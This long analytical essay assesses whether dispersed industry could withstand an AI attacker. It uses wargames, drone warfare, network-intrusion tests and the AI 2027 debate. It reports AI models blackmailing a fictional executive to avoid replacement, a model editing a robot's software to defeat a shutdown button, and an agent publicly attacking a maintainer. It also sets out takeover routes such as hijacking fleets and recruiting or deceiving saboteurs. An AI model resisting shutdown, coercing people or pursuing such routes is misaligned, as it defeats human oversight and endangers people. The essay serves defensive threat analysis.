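A government that cannot rely on the makers would want a way to stop dangerous machines itself. RAND explored this in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs held over two months starting in the spring of 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 players spent two hours playing the US president's senior security advisers. The story began after an attack through driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking control of factories.

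Players in every run wanted to shut down the machines most at risk and leave the others working. They doubted that the government could do this. It would need to know which machines were in use and which were vulnerable, and it would need cooperation from the companies that made and ran them, some of which were abroad. Some players thought that each machine should have a physical switch, because hijacked software might not respond to a stop command. Others raised concerns about security and civil rights if so many products had one.

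If a government can't shut off only the hijacked machines, it must either let them run or stop nearly everything. Either outcome may be good enough for an attacker that wants to halt industry.

The players also wanted to know quickly who was attacking. If it was China, many would have prepared for a military confrontation, but if it was a rogue AI they would have wanted China's help, and they could not do both. They asked for backup systems for essential services and communications the AI had not compromised. Those who discussed the public's role disagreed about whether civilians should destroy suspect machines. Some saw this as civil defence, and others feared that people would smash equipment the country needed to recover.

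An exercise like this can show how officials reason, but it isn't evidence of what an AI can do, because the designers decided in advance that the attack would succeed. Even the evidence about officials is limited, since only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts, and one run had 11 analysts and a single official. The finding that players wanted a targeted shut-off is still more persuasive than most of the others, because this desire came up in every run and would make sense whoever the attacker was.

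### A workshop and an automated plant

A small site can have its own targeted shut-off if its workers know every machine there. A machine shop with twenty workers, 50 kilometres from the nearest city, might have manually controlled lathes and a forklift that somebody drives, but no robots. An attacker would have to send hijacked machines from elsewhere, perhaps a few farm drones or a driverless vehicle, and the workers would probably see them coming. Dispersal helps here much as it did against bombers, because attacking a hundred such shops would take a hundred journeys.

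An automated plant near the city might have 300 robot arms, 40 carts, a dozen humanoids and five people on the night shift. An AI attacker would not need to send machines there, because it could use the ones already inside. If the plant moved to a remote valley, its robots would move with it. If a hundred plants used the same models, the attacker could try to hijack all of them on the same night, and the distances between them would not slow it down.

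The five people could still reduce the damage. If they cut the power as soon as the robots misbehaved, the plant would lose a few nights of production rather than the months needed to replace broken equipment. This depends on how many people are on site, how quickly they notice and whether they can reach a switch without walking among the robots.

Dispersing production is therefore useful against this attacker if people can run the sites by themselves, but may achieve nothing if the sites are small and robotic. Cost tends to push companies towards robotic sites. Germany's dispersed aircraft plants needed extra workers, and a company today would be tempted to fill those jobs with robots. If it bought the same model for every site, the sites would also share a weakness.

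The manual workshop has disadvantages too. It makes less per worker, can't make some products precisely enough, and probably buys its steel, bearings and electricity from automated plants. An attacker could stop it by disabling those plants, without sending anything to the workshop itself. A country that wanted to use workshops as insurance would have to give them large stocks of materials or protect the plants that supply them.

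Automated plants can reduce the danger without giving up their robots. They can use fixed arms inside fences wherever a humanoid isn't needed, keep mobile robots away from critical controls, and put power switches where people can reach them safely. These measures extend RAND's rule against unneeded abilities from single machines to whole buildings, and they work as well at one large plant as at a hundred small ones.

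### Paying, deceiving and threatening people

Almost every industrial site, including those without robots, has people near it. An AI confined to networks can message them, and some might do what it wants.

Russia already recruits strangers online to carry out sabotage in Europe. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held aid and satellite equipment bound for Ukraine, causing about £1 million of damage. Dylan Earl, a young man from Leicestershire who had been in contact online with the Russian mercenary group Wagner, organised the attack. His contact complained that he had acted without approval and said he could not now be paid. A British court sentenced Earl to 17 years in 2025. Two months after the London fire, a Ukrainian teenager set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius after recruiters promised him €10,000 and a BMW.

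These recruits never needed to meet whoever gave them orders, so in principle an AI could have done it. They also did limited damage. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, counted 34 Russian attacks in Europe in 2024, up from 12 the year before, with about a fifth aimed at industry. If all 34 had been aimed at random sites in one industry and half had destroyed their targets, then by the formula for random strikes, an industry with ten sites would keep about 17% of its output and one with a thousand sites would keep 98%.

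Dispersal works well in this example because each site needs its own saboteur. An AI might be able to recruit far more of them, since its copies could hold thousands of conversations at once in any language. With a hundred times as many attacks, the thousand sites would keep only 18%. The AI might also lack the restraint of a government that wants to avoid open war with NATO, but it would still have to find the recruits.

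AI agents have already tried to pressure people. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent published an article attacking his character and motives. He did not change his mind, and he wrote publicly about what had happened. In the same month a website called RentAHuman opened, where AI agents could hire people for errands. When Reece Rogers of *Wired* tried working through it, the jobs he found were largely publicity for AI companies.

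Models have made more serious threats in experiments. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair to avoid being replaced, and some did so in most runs. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the models few other options. The tests therefore show that models can resort to blackmail under unusual conditions, but they provide little evidence about whether a real person would give in.

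Deception may be more useful to an attacker than payment or threats, because the victim need not be willing to do harm. In 2024 criminals used faked video of senior colleagues to persuade a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer about $25 million. Similarly, a technician who receives a convincing order to stop a machine for inspection may believe he is doing his job. Unlike a hired stranger, he also has a key to the building and some knowledge of the equipment.

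### Is any attacker purely digital?

An AI that can act only through networks can still send messages to people's phones, and those people can act physically. Calling such an AI "digital-only" correctly describes what it can send but understates what it can cause. Disconnecting a plant from outside networks doesn't remove this risk, because its staff still have phones and one of them could damage the plant by hand.

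But people are much less dependable than hijacked machines. Most would refuse to burn down a factory for a stranger. Those who agreed might take the money and do nothing, or act on the wrong day, as Earl did. An attacker that wanted a hundred plants to stop at the same hour could come much closer with a hundred identical robots than with a hundred recruits.

The risk of discovery also grows with every person the attacker approaches. Suppose that one person in a hundred agrees, that half of those succeed, and that one in a thousand of those approached tells the police. Stopping a single chokepoint would take about 200 approaches, with an 82% chance that nobody told the police. Stopping a hundred scattered sites would take about 20,000 approaches. The police could then expect about twenty reports, and the chance of receiving none would be around two in a billion.

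These rates are invented. A report to the police would not by itself stop the AI, which could keep recruiting elsewhere, but police could warn other sites, watch the payment accounts and look for similar recruitment attempts. If the AI moved slowly to avoid attention, defenders would have time to repair one site before it attacked the next. An attacker that needs only one or two recruits would be much harder to catch, so chokepoints, where that few might be enough, need the closest protection.

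Dispersal also limits the damage a single disloyal employee can do. If one worker in a thousand would sabotage the workplace for money, a plant with 2,000 workers has an 86% chance of employing at least one. Splitting the same workforce among a hundred workshops of twenty doesn't change the chance that somebody would accept, but each saboteur could stop only one workshop. If each workshop makes the finished product, the expected loss is about 2% of output. If they all make different parts of it, one saboteur may still stop all production, as in the single plant.

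Two people in different towns are less likely to share a weakness than two robots of the same make, but one forged order that appears to come from head office could still fool the managers of a hundred sites. Scattered sites are safer if their managers can check an unusual order with someone they know, without relying on the company's network, and can carry on as normal until they have an answer.

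## What happens to dispersal if an AI has its own drones and robots?

An AI that commands its own drones can attack any site it can find and fly to, without needing a shared software flaw, a robot already inside the factory or a manager who believes a forged order. Range and the number of strikes therefore matter again, as they did with bombers. But a drone costs far less than a bomber and does not have to return, so both could be much greater than in 1944.

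The war between Russia and Ukraine is the best evidence of how scattered industry holds up against such weapons, because each country fires large numbers of cheap drones at the other. Because people choose the targets and command the forces on both sides, the war shows what the weapons can do to factories but not what an AI acting alone could do with them.

### Thirteen hundred arms makers

Ukraine made almost no weapons of its own when Russia began its full-scale invasion in 2022, according to Meduza's *Why Ukraine's defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026). By July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and was aiming for 20 million, as Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reports in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. Most of these are small drones that fly a few tens of kilometres, so they could not attack a distant factory.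 But Russian missiles can reach the workshops that build them, wherever in Ukraine they are.

Growth continued through 2026. By October, the procurement agency of Ukraine's defence ministry had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). Deliveries therefore rose by about 270%, not the 370% in the headline, and the figure covers only one agency's purchases rather than the country's whole output.

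More than 1,300 companies share the money for Ukrainian arms production, according to *Ukraine's Defence Industry Has Reached Its Growth Limit for Lack of Money and Staff* (Tserkovny, 2026), a Russian magazine's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article. Many hide their workshops in ordinary buildings, and some larger firms divide work among several sites. Ukraine does not publish a count of the factories it has lost, but the known losses include big plants with well-known addresses, such as the Kharkiv Aviation Plant, which Meduza pictured after Russian strikes in October 2026. Moving west has not guaranteed safety. In August 2025 Russian missiles hit an American-owned electronics factory at Mukachevo, close to the Hungarian border.

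The number of workshops cannot by itself explain why the industry survived. Russia launched more than 50,000 long-range drones at Ukraine in 2025, and Ukrainian defences stopped roughly four-fifths of them. Even if half of the remaining 10,000 were decoys without warheads, nearly four armed drones got through for every company in the industry. If Russia had known where all the workshops were and aimed only at them, it could probably have hit most of them. But it did not know where they all were, and it used most of its drones against cities, power stations and military targets.

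Working this way has been expensive. Industry officials told *The Wall Street Journal* that Ukraine's defense output had probably reached a ceiling (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's defense industry has likely hit a ceiling, industry officials tell WSJ*). Tserkovny says the causes include shortages of money and staff and the danger to plants, and that splitting the funds among so many companies holds back the most promising ones. Some firms now base themselves in Estonia or the United States, though this is relocation rather than dispersal.

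Dispersal also suits some products better than others. A few people can assemble a small drone from bought parts, but a cruise missile needs an engine and other components that few firms can supply. Vivdych reports that the head of the company that makes the Neptune cruise missile expects to build fewer than 1,000 in 2026. Even small drones have chokepoints, because many motors and batteries come from China and all the workshops need electricity from a grid that Russia bombs every winter.

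Ukraine's industry grew under attack, as Germany's did in 1944, but dispersal was not the main reason in either case. Meduza credits European funding for most of Ukraine's growth. Dispersal only had to keep Russia from stopping the production that this money paid for, and so far it seems to have done that.

### Drones beyond the Urals

Ukrainian drones now fly much further than the 1,600 kilometres that kept the tank factories of Chelyabinsk safe from German bombers. In June 2026 Zelensky said they had hit an oil refinery in Tyumen, east of the Urals, and had a range of 3,000 kilometres, according to the South China Morning Post's *Zelensky says Ukraine drones hit Russia's Tyumen, now have 3,000km range* (2026). In July they reached Omsk, in Siberia, about 2,500 kilometres from Ukraine. Radio Svoboda's *They Reached the "Unreachable Giant"* noted that almost all of Russia's important refineries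 were then within range. In November drones attacked Omsk again, for eight hours. Its refinery is Russia's largest and can process more than 21 million tonnes of crude a year (Fenbert, 2026, *Russia's largest oil refinery slammed by drones in 8-hour attack, Ukraine confirms*).

The longest-range strike that both sides have acknowledged hit Novy Urengoy, a gas town in the Russian Arctic, on 9 September 2026. The regional governor said that defenders had repelled the attack but that falling debris had started a fire. The Insider's *Ukrainian drone attack hits Russia's Novy Urengoy industrial site* (2026) puts the likely target about 2,800 kilometres from Ukraine, and Altman (2026), in *Ukraine Carried Out Its Deepest Drone Strike On Russia Ever*, gives a similar distance of 1,700 miles.

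The Insider called the record preliminary because nobody had yet established where the drones took off. A day later, Ukraine said its drones had flown more than 3,000 kilometres to hit Novy Urengoy and a second gas plant, and the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point identified them as its FP-1 model (Thomas, 2026, *Ukraine says drones hit Russia's gas heartland*). These statements make a launch from Ukraine likely, although both come from parties with an interest in the record.

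Much of the extra reach comes from flying only one way. An aircraft that can fly 2,000 miles can attack a target twice as far away if it doesn't have to return. A German commander could not lose a bomber and its trained crew on every flight. Ukraine can afford to lose an FP-1, which has no crew and cost about $55,000 in 2025.

Strikes on refineries do not always reduce Russia's fuel output by much. Nearly half of the deep strikes recorded in November 2026 hit the oil and gas industry, affecting around 60% of Russia's refining capacity, according to Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026). But an "affected" refinery can still be working a few weeks later. Reuters found in 2025 that Russian refineries had processed only about 3% less crude than the year before despite many attacks, because they had spare capacity and repaired damage quickly. The 2026 campaign reaches more refineries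 and has probably reduced output more, but Ukraine still has to strike the same refineries repeatedly. It struck the refinery at Perm, near the Urals, in August (Zoria, 2026, *Lukoil's Perm refinery struck 1,530 km from Ukraine's northern border, Kyiv confirms*) and set it on fire again in November (Zoria, 2026, *Russia's Perm refinery sits some 1,500 km from the front line*).

Russia has no region left like the Urals of 1941, and a refinery would be very hard to move or split up. It has relied instead on air defences, nets and cages around equipment, and cuts to mobile internet that drones might use to navigate. Some of these precautions disrupt civilian life. When the threat reached the region next to Novy Urengoy, several airports restricted flights and some schools moved lessons online, The Insider reports. At the Savasleyka air base, east of Moscow, staff painted fake aircraft on the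 tarmac and piled tyres on real ones. Ukraine said it still damaged five aircraft there in November, and Russian military bloggers mocked the precautions, Cole reports in *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets*.

An attacker can also reach distant sites with short-range drones by launching them from nearby. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from lorries near Russian air bases. One base, Belaya, is in eastern Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine and far beyond the drones' range. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of them.

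Moving the bombers anywhere else in Russia would not have put them out of reach of an attack like that, but dispersing them might have helped. They stood in the open at a few known airfields, and people spent a year and a half preparing to attack them. Attacking ten thousand workshops would require many more lorries, each at risk of being searched. An AI could plan the journeys faster and might hire drivers who did not know what they were carrying, but it could not make the lorries travel faster. After the attack, Russian police began to stop and search lorries, causing long queues on some roads. Such searches would seriously burden an industry whose workshops send one another parts every day.

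### Ten thousand workshops

Suppose a country has 10,000 equal workshops, each making a finished product, and an AI builds and launches 10,000 long-range drones a month, about twice Russia's rate of launches in 2025. Defenders stop 80% of the drones, and half of the rest miss or do too little damage to matter. One drone in ten therefore disables a workshop, so the AI can disable 1,000 workshops a month if it knows where to aim.

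It also has to find them. Suppose it finds 500 working workshops a month, and that the owner of a damaged workshop takes two months to reopen at a new address, which the AI has to find afresh. If $m$ is the number of drones launched each month, $k$ the chance that one of them stops a workshop, $d$ the number of workshops found each month and $r$ the repair time in months, the number out of action at any moment is about

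$$\min(mk,\ d) \times r$$

up to the total of 10,000. The AI can stop only as many workshops as it can both find and hit, and each stays shut for $r$ months. With these figures it stops 500 a month, so 1,000 are shut at once and the country keeps 90% of its output. This slightly favours the attacker, because it assumes that the AI uses its spare drones to make sure of every workshop it finds.

| Assumptions | Output kept |
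|---|---|
| As above | 90% |
| Ten times as many drones | 90% |
| Defenders stop no drones at all | 90% |
| Repair takes a year | 40% |
| The AI knows every address | 80% |
| The AI knows every address and has ten times as many drones | Almost none |
| The same, but repair takes a week | 77% |
| The same, with two-month repairs, but defenders stop 98% of drones | 80% |

The figures are invented, but they show that the answer depends on how many addresses the AI knows. While it is short of addresses, it gains nothing from having more drones or from getting past the air defences. Once it knows every address, the number of drones matters a great deal, and only very fast repair or very good defences save the workshops. The workshops also need to move after an attack, because if the owners rebuilt in the same place, an AI that found 500 workshops a month would know all 10,000 addresses in 20 months.

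While it looked for workshops, an AI could send its spare drones to attack power stations, railway junctions and steelworks, which nobody can hide. The 90% in the example therefore holds only if the workshops have their own electricity and large stocks of materials. Russia has used the same approach in its winter attacks on the Ukrainian grid, and many Ukrainian firms have bought generators in response.

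If a drone costs $55,000 and one in ten succeeds, the AI spends $550,000 for every workshop it stops. That is a poor bargain against a rented hall with a few machine tools, but an excellent one against a refinery. Attacking workshops would become more worthwhile if drones were cheaper or if dispersal weakened the defences. A thousand anti-drone teams could give ten large plants a hundred teams each, but if industry were spread across ten thousand workshops, each team would have to cover ten. Ukraine partly avoids this problem by watching the routes that drones fly and sending mobile teams to intercept them, so one team can protect many sites.

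### Finding, striking and holding

Of the three things an attacker might do to a workshop, AI would probably help most with finding it. In 1944 people searched photographs of German forests by eye and missed whole factories. An AI could compare satellite images of an entire country every day. If it had broken into company networks, it might not need the images, because workshops leave records when they order materials, use electricity, pay staff and receive deliveries. An attacker could use these records to locate a hand-operated lathe that it couldn't damage over a network, then send a drone.

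Secrecy is therefore harder to keep than it was in 1944, and it conflicts with the way modern companies work. A workshop that takes orders on paper and pays cash is harder to find, but it is also slower and harder to coordinate with others. Defenders could also use AI to plant false records or identify which real ones revealed a site. In the example, misleading the AI about half the addresses would halve the number it found each month, which would help more than shooting down additional drones.

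Striking a workshop stops it for a while, but people can then repair it. Occupying it would prevent repairs, so for the owner, the repair time in the formula is the length of the occupation.

An AI would need ground robots to enter buildings and check whether a workshop was still running, guard it against repair crews, or take its machines for the AI's own use. Ukraine uses ground robots mostly to carry supplies and bring back the wounded, but in 2025 one Ukrainian unit said that a remotely controlled robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days. People had to reload and service it every two days. An AI would need other robots to do that work, and those robots would need parts, power and a safe route to the site.

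Dispersal is a strong defence against occupation because every site needs its own occupying force. If it took ten robots to hold a workshop, holding all 10,000 would take 100,000, roughly the highest forecast for Chinese humanoid production in 2026. Holding one large plant with the same output might take a few hundred. An AI could need fewer robots if it held only the chokepoints and left the workshops without steel or electricity.

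Drones can partly hold an area by making it too dangerous to enter. Near the front in Ukraine, drones attack vehicles on supply roads so often that soldiers have covered long stretches with nets. An intact factory there may still be closed because nobody can reach it. In the example, drones that kept repair crews away for a year would reduce output from 90% to 40%, the same drop as if repairs took a year.

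Some contributors to AI-safety forums go much further and argue that cheap autonomous drones could soon serve as weapons of mass destruction without any new technology. They say people still control most military drones because it is hard to tell enemies from friends and civilians. An attacker that did not care whom it killed would not need to make that distinction, they argue, and cities are too large and have too many hiding places to protect completely. If they are right, an attacker could shut a city's factories by threatening the people who work in them.

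Critics on the same forums point out that anyone willing to kill indiscriminately already has cheaper means, such as conventional bombs or attacks on water supplies. They also think the remaining engineering, especially the software, is harder than it sounds, and that defenders have a fair chance of stopping the drones before they arrive. Others expect weak states to keep such weapons as a deterrent, as they might nuclear weapons, rather than use them.

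The critics are persuasive about terrorists but less so about an AI that could make drones in large numbers. Such an AI might have no cities to threaten in return, so it would lack the main reason states hold back. The proponents tend to treat a working prototype as a reliable weapon, even though defenders in the war in Ukraine have repeatedly adapted quickly. Dispersing industry into small towns would help against a drone attack because fewer workers would be exposed in any one place, but each town would be harder to guard.

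### What the AI would have to defend

An AI with its own machines has launch sites, fuel stores, repair shops and factories that a government can bomb, while an AI that acts only through networks may have few such targets. The aircraft that Ukraine says it damaged at Savasleyka, a base it had already struck in August, included MiG-31s, which Russia uses to launch missiles at Ukrainian cities. Damaging such an aircraft on the ground stops all the missiles it would have launched, whereas air defences have to stop them one at a time.

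Destroying an attacker's factories is harder. Ukraine has attacked Russia's main plant for long-range drones, at Yelabuga in Tatarstan, several times since 2024, yet Russia launched many more drones in 2025 than in 2024. A large plant can survive hits on some of its buildings and can support strong air defences.

An AI could also disperse its own production, and every argument for dispersal would then apply to it. It might do so more easily than people can, because robots do not need housing or schools near the workshop and could be moved every two months without opposition from workers. They would still need electricity, metals, electronics and spare parts, and a workshop full of robots leaves traces in delivery and power records, like one staffed by people. While the AI depends on human suppliers, the people hunting for its workshops can see those records better than it can, but they lose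 that advantage if the AI can falsify the records.

Counterattack therefore matters most early on. If all the drones in the example come from ten factories, destroying five halves the number of launches. It also halves the damage if the AI is short of drones rather than target locations. If the AI had a hundred hidden factories, the human side would be in Russia's position, with plenty of weapons but few known targets.

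### Buterin and Kokotajlo on "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published "AI 2027", a scenario about superhuman AI, in April 2025. In one of its two endings, AIs built in the United States and China combine into a system called Consensus-1, which covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In 2030 it kills most people with biological weapons, and its drones hunt down many of the survivors.

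In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks this victory is too easy. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. He does not dispute the scenario's dates or its assumption that the AI is hostile. If the strongest AI can build factories across whole landscapes by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters by then. New manufacturing methods should also let communities make much of their protective equipment locally, without global supply chains.

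Buterin says such defences would work only if three conditions hold. Local authorities must run physical security, including protection against drones, and Consensus-1 must not control all of those authorities. Consensus-1 must also be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. Buterin is unusually optimistic about preventing hacking, because developers with capable AI could find the flaws in their software before releasing it, though he admits that many security experts disagree.

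This is an argument for dispersing defences as well as factories. If a hundred cities had separate anti-drone systems, the attacker would have to defeat each one, provided the systems did not share a weakness. Buterin does not expect people to win outright, but he thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position, since it would have a great deal to lose by attacking.

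Kokotajlo (2025) answered point by point in comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a copy of the essay that he posted on the forum LessWrong. He accepts that real events would probably be messier than his scenario and that such defences might stop a sudden decisive strike, but he denies that they would stop Consensus-1 from winning the war that followed. Even if no AI could hack France's power grid and networks, he says, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the United States and China.

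The sizes of the economies support his view. The American and Chinese economies together are about fifteen times the size of France's. Ukraine has held out against Russia, whose economy is roughly ten times the size of its own, but with money and weapons from much richer countries. If Consensus-1 controlled the two largest economies, France could not count on help from any country with an economy of comparable size.

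Dispersal gives less protection as the AI's drone production grows. Suppose the AI in the workshop example knows every address and begins with 10,000 drones a month, which leaves the country with 80% of its output. If the AI doubles its production every six months, it reaches 50,000 drones a month after about 14 months and can keep every workshop shut. The delay from dispersal is valuable if people use it to destroy the AI's factories or build better defences, but it does little good if they only repair workshops.

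Kokotajlo also doubts anybody would build the defences in time. In his scenario, the most capable AIs are all hostile by then, but their makers trust them. The AIs could neglect the projects that would have worked and spend generously on the others, and people could not tell the difference. He thinks even a friendly AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, replied that six months matters much less if the AI needs years to build its physical forces. This seems right for drones and robots, which take factories and materials to make, but an AI that took command of existing armies would not have to wait.

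In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden suggested that a government might buy military AI from several companies so that no single system commanded every unit. This would disperse command instead of production. But he feared that the AIs might all turn out hostile and agree to share the spoils. Davidson saw no reason for them to side with one another over people, since any of them could expose the rest in return for a reward. Kokotajlo thought the United States could arrange its forces this way but would not, because it would be racing China and would already trust its AI.

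Buterin is more convincing about what could stop a first strike, and Kokotajlo about what would happen afterwards. Much of their disagreement is about how many independent powers would be left when the fighting began. If several large economies still had factories and armies outside the AI's control, scattered workshops could keep them supplied while they fought back. If only France did, its workshops might outlast its big plants by some months, but they could not match the output of the world's two largest economies.

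## What must an AI be able to do to move from one case to the next, and how close is it?

An AI that can only send data would need several new abilities before it could command machines of its own, and each would weaken a different defence. The table lists six of these abilities.

| Threshold | What it requires | An observable sign | What it adds to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stopping many sites at once by network | Getting into many companies' systems faster than their staff can respond | Unrelated plants in several countries stop on the same day | Shared weaknesses and number of strikes |
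| 2. Causing damage that takes months to repair | Knowing how each kind of plant fails, and defeating its safeguards | Attacks through data alone ruin large machines at several sites | Repair time |
| 3. Keeping control of a large hijacked fleet | Holding the machines after their owners try to recall them or shut them off | A maker loses control of thousands of robots for days | Number of strikes, and range around each machine |
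| 4. Directing enough people | Hiring or deceiving hundreds of people before the police notice | Investigators trace many acts of sabotage to an AI with nobody behind it | Range, to sites with no connected equipment |
| 5. Commanding a strike force that people still build and supply | Control of armed drones, and the skill to plan a campaign | An army lets one AI choose targets and launch without approval | Range and number of strikes |
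| 6. Self-supporting production | Mining, manufacturing, power and repair without human labour | A group of factories makes and repairs its own robots for a year without people | Number of strikes, for as long as the AI wants |

The cases are ordered to aid analysis and may not occur in that order. An army might put an AI in charge of its drones years before any AI could keep control of a hijacked fleet, and an AI might recruit saboteurs before it could damage a turbine.

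### Getting into networks

The best evidence on any of the thresholds comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can take them over. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers two of these networks, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. In both tests, the models started with access to the network and nobody defended it. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results.

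| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a small company | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a well-secured company | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

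Progress was quick. No model had completed even The Last Ones before April 2026, and a model completed Zero Energy much sooner than AISI had expected. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

At these prices, variety may not protect ordinary company networks for much longer. Learning each new set-up took 1,000 hours in the earlier example. But at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, getting into a hundred networks with nothing in common would cost about $16,800, and copies of the model could work on all of them during the same few days. Variety may still protect unusual machinery that a model finds hard to understand.

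The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that restrict the public version. A large company's security staff might well notice an intruder within fifteen hours, but many small industrial sites have nobody who would notice one.

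Safeguards are also a temporary obstacle, because anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it to remove them. In AISI's tests, the best open-weight model of June 2026 trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra should appear between about March and June 2027.

In 2017, NotPetya, malware written by people, stopped sites around the world. An AI without safeguards could probably now do the same to poorly defended companies, though no published test has measured an attack on many real companies at once. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised the country in November to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years (The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026).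 The centre thought China was probably the best equipped to carry one out, so it seems to have been warning about governments more than about an AI acting alone.

### Breaking the machinery

Lasting damage is harder to test because somebody has to provide machinery for the AI to break. The consulting firm Booz Allen came fairly close to such a test in its own isolated industrial laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI agents there met every objective in eight scenarios. In one, they went from the edge of a network to its industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. The agents were unfamiliar with the systems, but they tried something else when a route was blocked and moved physical equipment within minutes.

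Ruining a machine is much harder than moving it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) attributes the shortage of destructive attacks to attackers' limited knowledge of plants. A group that American agencies link to Iran has interfered with controllers at water, energy and government sites since at least March 2026. It copied files from the controllers and falsified what operators saw on their screens. A false reading can lead an operator to make a dangerous mistake, but it does not directly damage equipment.

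The security company Kaspersky expects this shortage of knowledge to ease. Industrial firms are asking public AI models about problems with their control systems, and Kaspersky thinks attackers will eventually benefit from the information that accumulates there. This is speculative, since it depends on what the AI companies keep and use for training. Models could also learn a great deal from manuals and accident reports, but these are a poor guide to the undocumented changes at a particular old steelworks.

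Defenders can use the same skill. Anthropic describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, had Claude imitate attacks on a physical model of a water treatment plant. They could then change the plant's defences and repeat the attack to see whether the changes worked. Operators who did this regularly might find a machine that bad commands could destroy, and fit a mechanical safeguard before an attack.

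The industrial tests show that unfamiliar controls no longer delay an AI for long, but nobody has publicly shown an AI causing damage that would take months to repair.

### Holding a fleet and directing people

To keep a hijacked fleet, an AI needs robots that can do something useful without their owners' help. The American company Figure tested its humanoids for about eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina and published the results in November 2025. The robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours of work, and their forearms failed more often than any other part. This is a respectable record, but it covers one repetitive job in a place that the company had prepared. Hyundai, which makes cars and owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, announced in January 2026 that its Atlas humanoids would start sorting parts at a car plant in 2028 and assembling components by 2030.

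A Xiaomi robot fits screws correctly 98% of the time. If a repair has fifty such steps and one failure spoils it, the robot would finish only about 36% of repairs ($0.98^{50}$). If it noticed each failure and could retry once with the same chance of success, it would finish about 98%. Noticing and correcting mistakes therefore matters more than a slightly better success rate. A saboteur doesn't need that reliability or the ability to correct mistakes, so an AI could use hijacked robots to attack factories long before it could use them to run one.

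Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, doubts that the current approach will give robots dexterity. He argued in 2025 that companies train humanoids mostly on video, while people rely on touch and have about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in each hand. The success rates of factory robots suggest that vision is enough for some jobs. His objection is stronger for work such as freeing a stuck bearing, where the worker often cannot see what is wrong.

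The AI must also keep control once the owners respond. In early 2026, Palisade Research, an American non-profit, put a language model in charge of a robot dog and gave people a shutdown button. In three of ten trials, the model saw somebody press the button and changed the robot's software so that the dog kept going. The button worked through software that the model could edit, so a switch that cut the battery would have stopped the dog every time. Keeping control of a fleet would be much harder, because its maker, its owners and the police would all be trying to recover it. There seems to be no published test of this. Today, a hijacker would probably lose the fleet within days, as batteries ran down and owners cut power to the chargers or used physical switches.

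Directing people may be easier, because software already does it. Delivery and taxi apps tell millions of workers where to go, and the workers comply because the work is legal and they get paid. In 2025, Anthropic gave an AI wider authority by letting Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, where it asked people to restock the shop. Claude lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts. Newer models did better later that year, although journalists testing a similar AI-run shop persuaded the AI to give away its stock.

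An AI could probably manage willing workers on a simple job now and hire a few people for harmless-looking errands. Directing hundreds of saboteurs would be harder, because one of them might tell the police even if the AI got better at conversation.

### Commanding an army that people supply

The hardware for a strike force already exists, since Ukraine alone makes millions of drones a year. Software is taking over parts of the flying. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Ukrainian units had used a program from the company Swarmer in more than a hundred operations, usually with three to eight drones. People chose the target, and the drones then coordinated when each would attack. Swarmer had tested up to 25 drones together. An attack on thousands of workshops would need far larger groups, as well as target lists, launch crews, maintenance and fuel.

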